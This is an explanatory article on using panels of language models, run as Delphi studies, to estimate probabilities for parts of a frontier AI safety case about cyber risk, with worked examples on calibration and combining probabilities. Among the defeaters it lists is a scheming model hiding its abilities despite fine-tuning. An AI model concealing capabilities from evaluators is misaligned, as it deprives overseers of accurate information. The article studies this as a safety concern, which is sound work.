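# Estimating probabilities in safety cases with Delphi panels of language models

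## Safety cases, their component probabilities and structured expert judgement

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes the usual definition, "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", and dates the formal introduction of safety cases to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. Researchers have since adapted the idea to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have begun to include safety cases in their governance frameworks.

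Engineers write such arguments because testing alone cannot establish very low failure rates. In commercial aircraft, catastrophic failures should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024, *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*). If all we know about a system is that it has run for some number of hours without failing, it has only about an even chance of running that long again without failing. A test long enough to support the aircraft figure would take around 115,000 years. Regulators certify aircraft anyway because the way engineers designed, analysed and checked the software gives them other reasons for confidence, which a safety case sets out in order.

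A decision-maker who reads a safety case must judge how far to trust it. One way is to give each part of the argument a probability and combine these into an overall figure. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, a study from Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, propose that language models supply the component probabilities. Several instances of a model act as a panel of experts and answer in rounds, as human experts do in a Delphi study.

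### A claim about seven days

Barrett and colleagues started from an existing template for an AI safety case. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute, sets out an argument that a model does not create unacceptable cyber risk. It is an inability argument, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes as an argument that the system could not do serious harm even if it tried. The top claim is supported by two others, that the model would not help attackers who use conventional methods and that it creates no risk of novel attacks. The claim about novel attacks is hard to support because nobody can test a model for a kind of attack that has not yet been described, so the template relies on monitoring after deployment. Barrett and colleagues expanded this part into a hypothetical fragment to find out what assessing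 it would involve.

One claim in the fragment is that the developer needs at most 7 days to detect a novel type of attack and take the AI system offline. Three further claims support it: monitoring detects every novel attack within 1 day, staff revise the safety case within 5 days of detection, and the company shuts the system down within 1 day of finding that the top-level safety claim no longer holds. These three are leaf claims, which rest directly on evidence and not on further claims.

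One, five and one days add up to seven only if each activity begins as soon as the previous one ends. Barrett and colleagues include this condition in the argument as a side-claim, a claim that justifies a step of inference. If the side-claim and the three leaf claims are all true, the seven-day claim must be true as well. Without the side-claim, the leaf claims don't guarantee the seven-day claim, because a weekend's delay between revision and shutdown would break the limit even if every leaf claim were true.

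Each leaf claim also has a side-claim about its evidence. For the shutdown claim, the evidence is a successful test of the company's emergency protocol, and the side-claim is that the test was representative of real conditions. Barrett and colleagues challenge this with a defeater, a specific doubt that undermines part of the argument if it holds. The defeater here is that there is evidence the company would not follow the protocol under pressure. The defeater for the detection claim is that attackers sometimes exploit a vulnerability for a long time before anyone notices, and work hard to avoid detection. Barrett and colleagues think this doubt is quite likely to hold. A defeater can cast doubt on a claim itself, on the quality of its evidence, or on the inference from the evidence to the claim.

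This small piece of argument needs seven probabilities: one for each of the three leaf claims given its evidence, one for each of the three side-claims about that evidence, and one for the side-claim that the activities follow without delay. Assessors may also want a probability for each defeater.

This way of building a case follows Assurance 2.0, a framework that Bloomfield and Rushby have developed since the manifesto *Assurance 2.0* (2020). Its users first assess the logic, checking that every step follows and that weighty evidence supports every leaf claim. They then search for defeaters and record in the case how they dealt with each one. Any remaining doubt must be small enough for the developer to accept openly as a residual risk. Users estimate probabilities last, and only for a case that has passed the logical assessment. An unresolved defeater leaves the claim it affects, and every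 claim above that one, unsupported, however high the other probabilities are. The probability of a defeater therefore has a more limited use than the probability of a leaf claim. It is an estimate, made before anyone has investigated, of how likely the doubt is to be right, and Barrett and colleagues use it to help decide which doubts to investigate first.

### The probability of a claim given its evidence

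Bloomfield and Rushby write confidence in a leaf claim as P(C|E), the probability that claim C is true given evidence E. This probability is an assessor's subjective degree of belief, but it must still obey the ordinary rules of probability. It applies to what they call the "something useful" claim, not the "something measured" claim. In the shutdown example, the measured claim would be that the company ran its protocol on a certain day and the system went offline within so many hours, which can be confirmed from the logs. The logs don't establish the useful claim, which is that the company will do the same when a real attack has just made its safety case false.

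A made-up calculation shows how much of P(C|E) can come from outside the evidence. Suppose an assessor believes, before seeing any test, that there is a 70% chance the executives would go through with a real shutdown. A company that would go through with it passes a drill 95% of the time. A company that would not still passes 80% of the time, because a drill costs little. By Bayes' rule, the probability after a successful drill is

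(0.70 × 0.95) / (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.80) ≈ 0.73.

The drill has added about three percentage points. The rest was there beforehand.

Bloomfield and Rushby warn that P(C|E) may be high only because the prior probability P(C) was high, so they ask assessors to weigh the evidence separately. One of their measures, which they take from Keynes, is the base-10 logarithm of P(C|E) divided by P(C). The drill scores about 0.02. An assessor who moves from a neutral 0.5 to a confident 0.9 scores 0.26, which they still call lukewarm. Better evidence would be something surprising in a company that was going to back down, such as a record of the same executives withdrawing a profitable product at short notice. If an assessor, whether a person or a language model, reports only the final 73%, the reader can't tell how much of it is due to the evidence.

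Many practitioners distrust attempts to quantify confidence in safety cases. Barrett and colleagues cite the interview study *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), in which 1 of 19 practitioners had a positive view of quantitative methods and 13 had a negative one. Some doubted that anyone could reliably reduce qualitative material to a single value. Assessors can avoid ordinary probabilities by counting defeaters, so that 5|8 means they have resolved five doubts out of eight. However, the count does not specify how much confidence each resolved doubt should add.

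Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give one cautionary example about verbal estimates of probability and one about numerical estimates. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently, and the misunderstanding contributed to the failure. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, managers relied on numerical risk estimates, while engineers had serious but unquantified worries about seals in cold weather. In their 2024 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby held that the absolute values mean little and that the numbers are useful for comparing one argument with another, or one part of an argument with the rest.

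### Probability in a claim and confidence in a claim

Some claims contain a probability of their own. For example, a developer might claim that misuse of its system has at most a 1% chance of causing more than $1 billion of harm in a year, and an assessor might be 90% confident in that claim. The 1% is a limit on the risk itself, while the 90% reflects how well the argument supports that limit. If the developer raises the limit from 1% to 5%, the assessor's confidence should rise even though the system hasn't changed, because the weaker claim is easier to defend.

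Barrett and colleagues explain the difference with a weather forecaster who says tomorrow will be sunny. If such forecasts have been wrong 1 time in 20, and the record is a fair guide to the future, the forecaster can add that she is 95% confident in the forecast. Bloomfield and Rushby call a probability stated in the claim internal and the assessor's confidence external. When the decision depends on a failure rate, they advise stating the rate in the claim and arguing for it explicitly.

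The wording of a panel question determines which of the two probabilities the panellists estimate. A panellist could sensibly give 0.5% for the internal probability ("How likely is harm above $1 billion?") and 90% for the external one ("How likely is it that the 1% limit holds?"). The weather analogy is imperfect because the forecaster's 95% comes from a long record of days on which the sun did or did not shine, and no comparable record exists of AI companies deciding whether to shut down a flagship system because of a novel attack.

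### Where measurement stops

Some components hardly need judgement. The template includes a claim that the AI system scored no higher than a certain baseline in an evaluation. This claim follows from the test record, and Barrett and colleagues say that an assessor can set P(C|E) to 1. Whether the company can revise the safety case within the five-day limit is also fairly easy to measure. The company can rehearse the revision several times and record how long it takes, although a rehearsal on a familiar kind of attack may be quicker than a real revision.

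The probability of detection is harder to estimate because a company can count the novel attacks that its monitoring caught, but not the ones that nobody found, so it does not know what fraction it is catching. The wording of the leaf claim, that monitoring detects *all* novel attacks within a day, adds another difficulty. If monitoring has a 90% chance of catching each attack in time, and the attacks are independent, the chance of catching ten out of ten is only about 35%. An assessor who answers "90%" may be estimating the fraction of attacks caught in time instead of the probability required for the safety case, which is the probability that all of them are.

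The shutdown claim depends almost entirely on judgement. Engineers can test whether the protocol works when someone starts it. But estimating whether executives would start it means forecasting how particular people would act in a situation they have not yet faced, in which revenue would stop the same day and the evidence of an attack might still be in dispute. Barrett and colleagues call this kind of component one of the most interesting and challenging, and they looked to the forecasting literature for a method.

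### The Delphi method and the IDEA protocol

Other industries have faced this problem. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for instance, uses expert elicitation, the systematic collection of probabilities from specialists, to estimate the risks of nuclear power plants. Asking the specialists for a number together in one room is the simplest method, but the most senior person may speak first, and others may keep quiet or defer.

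The Delphi method collects estimates from experts without bringing them together. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, described it in 1963. In their experiment, seven experts answered a series of questionnaires about how many atomic bombs an enemy would need to cut American munitions output by a given amount. In the general method, a coordinator asks each expert the same question separately, along with the reasons for their answer. The coordinator then sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers, and each expert revises or keeps their estimate. The rounds continue until the answers settle or the number of rounds reaches a fixed limit.

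Anonymity removes the pressure to defer to senior experts, but panellists still feel pressure to agree with the group. Their estimates may converge because one expert pointed out something the others had missed, or because those whose answers lay far from the middle felt exposed and moved towards it. A coordinator cannot tell which happened from the final spread of answers alone.

The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) is a modified Delphi procedure. Experts first study the material and answer alone. They then see each other's answers and, unlike in strict Delphi, discuss them with a facilitator. The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, and the experts don't have to agree. Each expert then gives a second private estimate, and the coordinator combines these mathematically, often by taking a plain average. Roger Cooke and his followers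 instead give more weight to experts who do well on questions with known answers.

For a quantity, the protocol puts four questions to each expert:

1. What is the lowest value it could plausibly take?
2. What is the highest?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you that the truth lies between your lowest and highest values?

The expert gives the bounds first so that she considers the extremes before settling on a best estimate. The fourth answer, her confidence in the range, makes ranges from different experts comparable. Two experts may both give a range of 40 to 90, but one may be 60% sure of it and the other 95% sure. The coordinator can rescale both ranges to a common confidence level.

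The four questions suit the detection claim if the coordinator asks about a frequency, such as how many of the next 100 novel types of attack monitoring would catch within a day. In principle, somebody could later count them and check whether the number fell within the expert's range. The questions suit the shutdown claim less well because it concerns a single event. A company either shuts its system down on a particular occasion or it doesn't, and neither outcome reveals a "true" probability against which to check the range. The range is still useful because it shows how firmly the expert holds the estimate.

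*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a small workshop in which cybersecurity experts followed the IDEA protocol. They worked on one step of a cyber risk model rather than on a safety case. The risk model traces the sequence of events from an attacker's first attempt to the resulting damage. The experts estimated the chance that a criminal group would succeed in creating malware with help from a language model, given the hardest task that the language model could solve on a security benchmark. The organisers supplied a starting figure of 25% for a group without such help. The experts had 15 minutes for each of five tasks: seven and a half to read and make a first estimate, five for discussion, and two and a half to revise the estimate.

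Seven experts answered every question. Their estimates rose to between 30% and 35% for the models of the time, and to between 40% and 65% for a model able to solve the hardest tasks. The experts disagreed widely, and the organisers dropped the answers of two who had misread the question. A single misreading can shift the average of such a small panel. People with expertise in both AI and a given field of risk are hard to find, which is the reason Murray, Barrett and colleagues give for exploring language models as estimators in their own risk modelling.

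### Scoring probability estimates

A single outcome cannot show that a probability was right. If an expert gives a claim a 70% chance and the claim proves false, she may have misjudged the probability or merely been unlucky. Forecasters therefore use several measures to assess probabilities over many questions with known answers.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. An expert is well calibrated if about 70% of the claims she puts at 70% turn out true, and likewise for other probabilities. The expected calibration error measures the mismatch, with zero meaning perfect calibration. To calculate it, one sorts the estimates into groups by stated probability, finds each group's gap between the average estimate and the fraction of claims that came true, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size.

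Resolution measures how well the estimates separate claims that come true at different rates. It is high when claims with high estimates come true much more often than claims with low ones, and zero when claims come true at the same rate whatever their estimate.

The Brier score covers both. It is the average squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. A 90% estimate scores 0.01 if the claim is true and 0.81 if it is false. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

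Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla each assign probabilities to the same 100 claims, 70 of which turn out to be true. Anna knows only the overall rate, so she gives every claim a probability of 70%. Ben can tell stronger claims from weaker ones. He gives a probability of 90% to 60 claims, of which 54 are true, and 40% to the other 40, of which 16 are true. Carla sorts the claims into the same two groups as Ben but gives the strong group 100% and the weak group 30%.

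| | Estimates | Expected calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 70% for all | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Ben | 90% or 40% | 0 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Carla | 100% or 30% | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.16 |

Resolution here is the average squared distance between each group's success rate and the overall 70%, weighted by group size. Anna is perfectly calibrated, but her estimates don't help anyone find the weak claims. Carla has a better Brier score than Anna even though she called 60 claims certain and 6 of them were false.

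Which fault matters more depends on how the probabilities will be used. A developer could use Carla's numbers to find the weakest part of an argument, as Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, because she puts the claims in the right order, but not to compare the final figure with a fixed threshold for deployment, because six of her certainties were false. The Brier score also penalises miscalibration only lightly near 100%, where a safety case needs its probabilities to be. If an assessor gives 99% to claims that turn out true only 90% of the time, the miscalibration adds less than 0.01 to her score, yet those claims fail ten times as often as she stated.

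All of these measures require outcomes. The shutdown claim will have one only if a novel attack occurs and a company has to decide, and by then the safety case will already have served its purpose or failed to. Anyone who wants to score an assessor of such claims before then has to use other questions and argue that skill on them carries over.

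## How a panel of language models produces a probability

Barrett and colleagues wrote a program that puts one question to 50 copies of the same language model, shows each copy the others' answers, and asks again. The model is GPT-4o-mini, a small, inexpensive OpenAI model whose knowledge ends in October 2023. Two later research groups built similar panels to estimate cyber risk. The three methods differ in whether panellists see each other's answers and in how the program combines the answers.

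### The Arcadia Impact pipeline

Every panellist receives a prompt that assigns it an expert role, or persona, such as macroeconomist or regulatory policy analyst. There are 40 roles for 50 panellists, so the program uses the first ten roles on the list twice. The prompt also describes an event and asks for the probability, from 0% to 100%, that it will happen by a given date. Barrett and colleagues suggest that for a leaf claim the description could include the evidence behind the claim, or that panellists could look up documents themselves.

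Copies of one model tend to give similar answers to similar prompts. Because good Delphi studies need diverse perspectives, Barrett and colleagues also raised the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each next piece of text. The model raises the probability of each option to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a panellist at temperature 1 would write "70" with a probability of 80% and "40" with a probability of 20%. At 1.5, which they chose, those probabilities become about 72% and 28%. They found the answers too similar at 0 and useless at 2. Settings between 1 and 1.75 gave much the same results. However, raising the temperature only adds random variation and doesn't give any panellist information that the others lack.

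After each round the program calculates the mean of the 50 answers and their standard deviation, a measure of their spread. If the standard deviation is below 10 percentage points, the program stops. Otherwise it sends every panellist the group's statistics and the individual answers, and asks again, for up to five rounds. This rule tests only for agreement, whereas a coordinator of human experts may also stop because the answers have stopped changing. If half the panel stays at 30% and the other half at 70%, the standard deviation is 20 points, so the program keeps asking even though the answers no longer change. If the first answers are close together, the program stops before any panellist sees another's answer.

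### Weights that reward steadiness

The final probability is a weighted average. The program gives each panellist a weight of 1/s, where s is the standard deviation of that panellist's answers across the rounds. Barrett and colleagues intend this weighting to favour "stable and credible contributions".

In an invented example, a panel of three has up to three rounds to estimate the probability that a company would shut down its AI system within a day if its safety case failed. After the first round, the economist and the policy analyst take into account that the company once overrode its own emergency protocol, but the futurist ignores this.

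| Panellist | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Standard deviation (points) | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Futurist | 80% | 82% | 81% | 1 | 87% |
| Economist | 60% | 40% | 20% | 20 | 4% |
| Policy analyst | 50% | 40% | 30% | 10 | 9% |

The plain average of the last answers is 44%, but the weighted average is 74% because the futurist has nearly all the weight. If a real attack comes and the company keeps its system running, the weighted average has a Brier score of 0.55 and the plain average 0.19 (lower is better). If the futurist had been right, the weights would have improved the answer, but the program would have assigned the same weights in both cases because it never compares a panellist's answers with an outcome. Cooke's weights for human experts, by contrast, come from questions with known answers.

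In a test on forecasting questions, Barrett and colleagues found some sign that the panel was wrong more often when its members disagreed more. But that finding is about how much panellists differ from each other on one question, while the weights depend on how far a single panellist's estimate moves.

The formula also fails for a panellist whose estimate never changes, because a standard deviation of zero makes the weight infinite. If the panel agrees in the first round, the formula fails for every panellist. Barrett and colleagues don't explain how they handled these cases, although they have published their code. They also describe the result as an average across panellists and rounds, which suggests that answers may still count after a panellist has revised them. Counting them would raise the result in the example to 76%.

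For the forecasting test, they drew an interval around each probability by treating it as if it came from ten observations. With a flat prior, an estimate of 70% then gets a 95% interval from about 39% to 89%. With 100 imaginary observations, the interval would have run from about 60% to 78%, even though the panel knew no more. The interval's width therefore depends on the number the analyst chooses, whatever the panellists thought.

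### The Scalable Delphi protocol

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, keep closer to the way human panels work. They write a panellist's answer as

q(j, r) = M(Q, E, π(j), F(r−1)).

M is the language model, Q is the quantity to estimate, and E is the evidence. Panellist j has the persona π(j), and F(r−1) is the feedback from the previous round, which is empty in round 1. Because the organiser writes down every input, she can change one, such as a piece of evidence, and run the panel again to see how much the answer changes.

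For questions about cyberattacks, the panel has five personas: a defensive security specialist, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a threat intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. Each gives an estimate, a plausible range and a written rationale. Another language model instance then acts as mediator. It receives the answers without names and summarises the spread, the main arguments for higher and lower values, and the points of agreement, but it is not allowed to recommend a value. The panellists read the summary, then revise or confirm their estimates and briefly justify their decision.

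When Lorenz and Fritz repeated three studies that had used human experts, they ran two rounds to match the originals. They ran only one round when they tested the panel on benchmark scores. To combine the answers, they used the mean for most single values and the median where the answers were skewed, as with the number of attackers, because one very large answer can raise the mean a lot.

In the repeated studies, the panellists also kept a record of their earlier answers, as the human experts could. The organiser could instead have them answer each question without that record. For a safety case, keeping the record might help a panellist make its estimates for detection and shutdown consistent, but a misreading of the first question could carry over to the rest.

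### The SaferAI pipeline

The third method comes from SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) presents nine models of cyber risk, which needed thousands of estimates. Each risk model divides an attack into steps, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques. For each step, the estimator gives the probability that the attackers succeed, assuming that the previous step worked and that they have an AI system of a certain ability.

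Five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, play five cybersecurity experts. Prompts take each one through a fixed sequence of steps. The panellist is first given the estimate for attackers without AI. It then breaks a benchmark task into the actions needed to solve it, assesses how hard these are, and considers what an AI system that can solve the task could do for an attacker. Next, it makes a first estimate, works out what its range of uncertainty would imply, and gives its final figures. The panel has only one round because adding a second in an early trial made no significant difference to the quality of the estimates. A human cybersecurity expert then checked all the values for plausibility.

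Murray and colleagues keep each panellist's answers separate instead of averaging them. For a probability, they fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, to each panellist's best guess and range. They then simulate the attack many times, each time picking one panellist at random and drawing the values for every step from that panellist's curves. This preserves any tendency for a panellist who is pessimistic about one step to be pessimistic about others. If each step's value came from a different panellist, high and low values would partly cancel and the overall risk would look more certain than it is.

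| | Arcadia Impact | Scalable Delphi | SaferAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 in the repeated studies | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Panel | 50 panellists in 40 roles | 5 personas | 5 personas |
| Rounds | 1 to 5 | 2 in the repeated studies | 1 |
| Feedback | Statistics and individual answers | Summary by a language model | None |
| Result | Average weighted by steadiness | Mean or median | Distribution that keeps the disagreement |

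A Delphi study in the strict sense needs at least two rounds with anonymous feedback between them. The repeated studies of Lorenz and Fritz meet this definition. The Arcadia Impact pipeline meets it only when the panel fails to agree in the first round. The procedure that Murray and colleagues call an LLM Delphi process does not meet the definition, because it is a survey of five personas. Their human experts, who estimated the values for one of the nine risk models, went through two rounds with a discussion in between.

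### Costs and running times

A human Delphi study with three rounds typically takes three to four months, according to a guide that Lorenz and Fritz cite. Specialists may charge several hundred dollars an hour. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts and recruited nine. They asked each expert for 50 estimates per round, with ranges and rationales.

When Lorenz and Fritz repeated the small malware workshop of Murray, Papadatos and colleagues with GPT-5.1, the run cost $1.69 and took five minutes. It needed 55 calls to the model, which is consistent with ten answers and one mediator's summary for each of five tasks. They also repeated the 50 ransomware estimates from the SaferAI study. This cost $10.94 with GPT-5.1 and $75.59 with Claude Opus 4.1, or about 22 cents and $1.51 per estimate, and took about eleven minutes with either model. The runs they report cost about $530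 in total, and preliminary and discarded runs brought that to about $1,200.

These figures don't include the work of assembling the evidence and writing the questions. Lorenz and Fritz could use material that human researchers had already prepared. A developer with a new safety case would have to prepare its own, which may take far longer than eleven minutes.

### Eight doubts about a safety case

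LLM panels have mostly supplied estimates for risk models, such as those for ransomware and malware, rather than for safety cases. The closest work outside AI is PrivateAIDelphi (2025). Papakonstantinou and colleagues presented it at a reliability engineering conference as a method for assessing safety-critical systems, and Lorenz and Fritz describe it as AI-assisted identification of nuclear reactor risks. A list of risks can help engineers find defeaters, but someone still has to estimate how likely each defeater is to hold.

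As of October 2026, the only known published application to a safety case is by Barrett and colleagues. They ran their panel ten times on each of the eight defeaters in the cyber template and reported the mean and standard deviation of the ten results for each.

| Defeater, in brief | Mean estimate | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers may have better training data than evaluators | 73% | 4 |
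| Cyber harms may outpace monitoring | 71% | 6 |
| Serious attack methods may remain secret | 69% | 5 |
| Combined test scores may miss real capabilities | 68% | 5 |
| Developers have incentives not to shut down | 67% | 6 |
| Evaluators may choose tasks that suit the developer | 66% | 4 |
| Evaluators may not see how others have enhanced similar models | 62% | 7 |
| A scheming model may hide its abilities despite fine-tuning | 19% | 5 |

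Fine-tuning is further training on chosen examples, which evaluators use here to bring out abilities that a model might conceal.

In their worked example, Barrett and colleagues assumed illustrative probabilities of 60% for the claim about detection, 90% for the claim about revision and 80% for the claim about shutdown. The panel did not estimate the probability of any leaf claim.

They see the low standard deviations as a benefit of the method. But a single run ranks the seven likely doubts poorly, since their means all lie within 11 points. The doubt about shutdown incentives has a mean over ten runs that is four points lower than that of the doubt about monitoring, but about one run in three would rank it higher if the runs are normally distributed with the standard deviations in the table. This matters if a developer uses the estimates to decide which doubts to investigate first.

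The results also vary more than expected from 50 independent panellists. Suppose their answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, twice the limit for agreement. The plain average of 50 such answers should vary from run to run by only about 3 points (20/√50), but the observed variation is between 4 and 7 points. The weighting may be one cause, since a few steady panellists can dominate the average. The feedback may be another, if panellists follow the first round's chance lean. Either would make the average vary as much as that of a much smaller panel.

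### What the panel estimated

The pipeline was designed for forecasting questions with a deadline, and the defeaters have none. The second defeater in the results table is "Cyber risks may outpace monitoring". If this means that it could happen at some point, the probability is close to 100%. It could also mean that at least one new type of attack will do harm next year before the developer notices, or that most new types will. These readings have different probabilities, and until somebody chooses one, no observation could show that the estimate of 71% was too high or too low.

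The original wording in *Safety case template for frontier AI* combines two doubts. The first is that harm from new kinds of attack could happen faster than monitoring staff can notice and respond. The second is that monitoring may miss harm from open-source models that other people have adapted. The second doesn't arise for a developer that keeps its model on its own servers, so such a developer couldn't tell how much of the 71% applied to its case.

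The doubt about shutdown has a similar problem. Shutting down a profitable system costs money, so developers almost certainly have an incentive not to do it. But the safety case depends on whether that incentive would delay a shutdown beyond the one-day limit. If one panellist estimated the probability that the incentive exists and another the probability that it causes such a delay, their answers could both be sensible and still differ by 50 points.

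Barrett and colleagues also describe the estimates in two ways, as the probability that a defeater will "take place" and as the probability that it will be "sustained", meaning that investigators look into the doubt and conclude that it is justified. These probabilities can differ. Harm might outpace monitoring even though investigators had dismissed that possibility, or investigators might uphold the doubt about monitoring for a system that nobody ever attacks. A question to the panel would also need to state which countermeasures are in place. The template suggests several, such as working with national cybersecurity authorities to learn about secret attack methods. Barrett and colleagues expect further work on the case to reduce or remove most of the doubts.

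It is hard to know why seven such different doubts received such similar probabilities. The panel may have considered each one and found them about equally likely, or GPT-4o-mini may tend to give about two-thirds to any plausible statement that something "may" go wrong. The 19% for scheming fits both explanations, because that doubt was less plausible to begin with, since the template describes current models as very unlikely to be capable of such deception.

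### Writing a question that somebody could settle

An ambiguous question can change a panel's answer by a factor of three, as Lorenz and Fritz found when they repeated the ransomware study. One question was about the average ransom, and the information sheet listed an average payment of $550,000 and a payment rate of 30%. The average is $550,000 among victims who pay, but about $165,000 if those who pay nothing are included. The human experts used the first figure. Four of the five GPT-5.1 panellists and four of the five Claude Opus 4.1 panellists started from the second. They had some reason to, because the question asked for the average across all successful attacks.

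Lorenz and Fritz found the cause in the panellists' reasoning traces, the working that a model writes before its answer. The Opus panel's final rationales did not mention it. The second round made the problem worse. The mediator noted in its summary that one estimate was notably higher than the rest, and the only Opus panellist to have started from $550,000 cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question to ask about victims who pay, every panellist started within 6% of $550,000.

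An organiser could check for such misreadings before the first round. *PSI-Delphi*, by Khan and Prithula, asks each model to restate the task, the things it has to rate and the key terms in its own words, and excludes any model that gets these wrong. Its panel of three different models scores how strongly education regulation should protect students, data, institutions and so on, so it produces weights rather than probabilities. The check would suit a safety case just as well. If each panellist first had to explain what would count as harm outpacing monitoring, the organiser would see the different readings before averaging the estimates.

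A more specific question makes it more likely that panellists will all estimate the same thing. One example, quoted in the discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is how likely a certain attacker is to succeed with a certain technique against a certain target, given an AI system that can solve benchmark tasks up to a certain difficulty. The organiser fills in these four details before the panellists answer. One commenter doubted that such detail helps and guessed that experts would do better if asked directly about the overall outcome.

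Even with the blanks filled in, nobody can look up the answer, because it is a latent quantity, a success rate under assumed conditions. To be settled, a question needs an event, a date and somebody to decide what happened. The monitoring defeater could become:

> In January 2029, an independent team will review all cyberattacks from 2027 in which investigators found that the attackers had used this AI system, and in which at least one technique was missing from the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue on 1 January 2027. If the team finds any such attacks, will it conclude that the developer's monitoring took more than 24 hours from the first intrusion to flag at least one of them?

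The 24-hour figure comes from the leaf claim about detection. Using the catalogue avoids a dispute about what "novel" means, and the year's delay allows for attacks that are discovered late. If the team finds no such attacks, the question lapses. The review would still miss attacks that nobody ever discovers.

A developer that has to decide about deployment this winter can't wait until 2029 for an answer. It could hire outside specialists to carry out ten unfamiliar attacks on test systems over the next three months, without warning the monitoring staff, and ask the panel beforehand whether the staff will flag all ten within 24 hours. But the specialists' attacks may be easier to spot than those of criminals who have spent months avoiding detection, so the leaf claim would still need a side-claim that the drill was representative.

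## What combining the components demands of each estimate

An assessor who has a probability for every leaf claim and side-claim must then combine them into one probability for the claim above. The assessor combines seven probabilities for the claim that the developer can detect a novel attack and take its system offline within 7 days. Barrett and colleagues tried the two rules then available in Assurance 2.0, the product of the probabilities and the sum of doubts.

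### Multiplying probabilities and adding doubts

Both rules rely on the logic of the argument. If all the supporting claims are true, the parent claim must be true, so it is at least as probable as the supporting claims are together. If the supporting claims are independent, meaning that the truth of one has no bearing on the probability of the others, this joint probability is the product:

P(all true) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

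With the illustrative values of 0.6 for detection, 0.9 for revision and 0.8 for shutdown, the product is 0.43.

The sum of doubts approaches the same question from the other side. The doubt about a claim is 1 minus its probability. The argument fails if at least one supporting claim is false, and the probability of that cannot exceed the individual doubts added together:

P(all true) ≥ 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)

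The three doubts are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2, which add up to 0.7, so the probability that all the leaf claims are true is at least 0.30. When the doubts add up to more than 1, this lower bound is negative, and the assessor replaces it with zero.

This lower bound holds however the claims depend on each other. It is exact when the doubts are mutually exclusive, so that no two claims can be false together. Barrett and colleagues mistakenly write that it is exact when the doubts are independent. For example, if we consider only detection and shutdown, with independent doubts of 0.4 and 0.2, both claims are false with a probability of 0.08. Adding the doubts counts those cases twice and gives 0.6, but the chance that at least one claim is false is 0.52.

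The probability that all the claims are true also cannot exceed the probability of the least likely claim. Given only the leaf values, it could therefore be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.60, depending on how the claims are related.

The side-claims lower the result further. Barrett and colleagues assumed 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7 for the side-claims about the evidence for detection, revision and shutdown, and 0.8 for the side-claim that the activities follow without delay. The product of all seven values is 0.17, which they round to 0.2 when they first report it. The doubts add up to 1.5, so the other rule gives 0.

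Both figures measure how likely the argument is to hold, which is not quite the probability that the system would be offline within 7 days. If detection took two days, revision three and shutdown one, the developer would meet the limit even though the leaf claim about detection was false. Barrett and colleagues treat the supporting claims as necessary as well as sufficient, which makes the 7-day claim look less likely than it is.

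### Why 95% overall needs 99.3% in each component

Barrett and colleagues then worked backwards from a target of 95% for the seven-day claim. If all seven components have the same probability p, the product rule requires p⁷ = 0.95, so p is 99.27%. The sum of doubts requires 7(1 − p) = 0.05, so p is 99.29%. The results are close because the sum of doubts double counts only cases where more than one component is false. Such cases are rare when each doubt is small, so the double counting hardly matters.

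To meet the target, the developer can divide 5 percentage points of doubt among the seven components, or about 0.7 points each on average. The shares need not be equal. If rehearsals removed almost all doubt about the revision claim and its side-claim, the other five components could have one point each. But a single component at 95% would use up all 5 points. The fragment is only a small part of a safety case. If a full case had 70 such components, each would need a probability of about 99.93% to meet the same target.

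Suppose a panel gives each of seven components a probability of 99.3%, and every estimate is 5 points too high. The developer believes it has reached 95% overall, but the true product is 0.943⁷, or about 66%. Excessive caution distorts the result about as much in the other direction. If the panel gives 95% to seven components whose true probability is 99.3%, the overall figure is 70% instead of 95%.

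The estimates lie near the top of the scale, where errors in different directions can't partly cancel as they would near the middle. An estimate of 99.3% can be at most 0.7 points too low but many points too high. Such estimates are also hard to verify. A statistician would need to see about 430 independent claims all come true before saying, with 95% confidence, that claims of this kind are true at least 99.3% of the time.

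What an error costs depends on what happens if the argument is wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula for this, in which P is confidence in the argument:

risk = P × (risk if the argument is right) + (1 − P) × (risk if it is wrong)

Suppose the chance of a billion-dollar loss is 1% if the argument is right and 20% if it is wrong. At 95% confidence in the argument, the overall risk is about 2%. At 66% confidence, it is about 7%, so errors of 5 points in the components have more than tripled the risk, though it is still far below the 34% chance that the argument is wrong.

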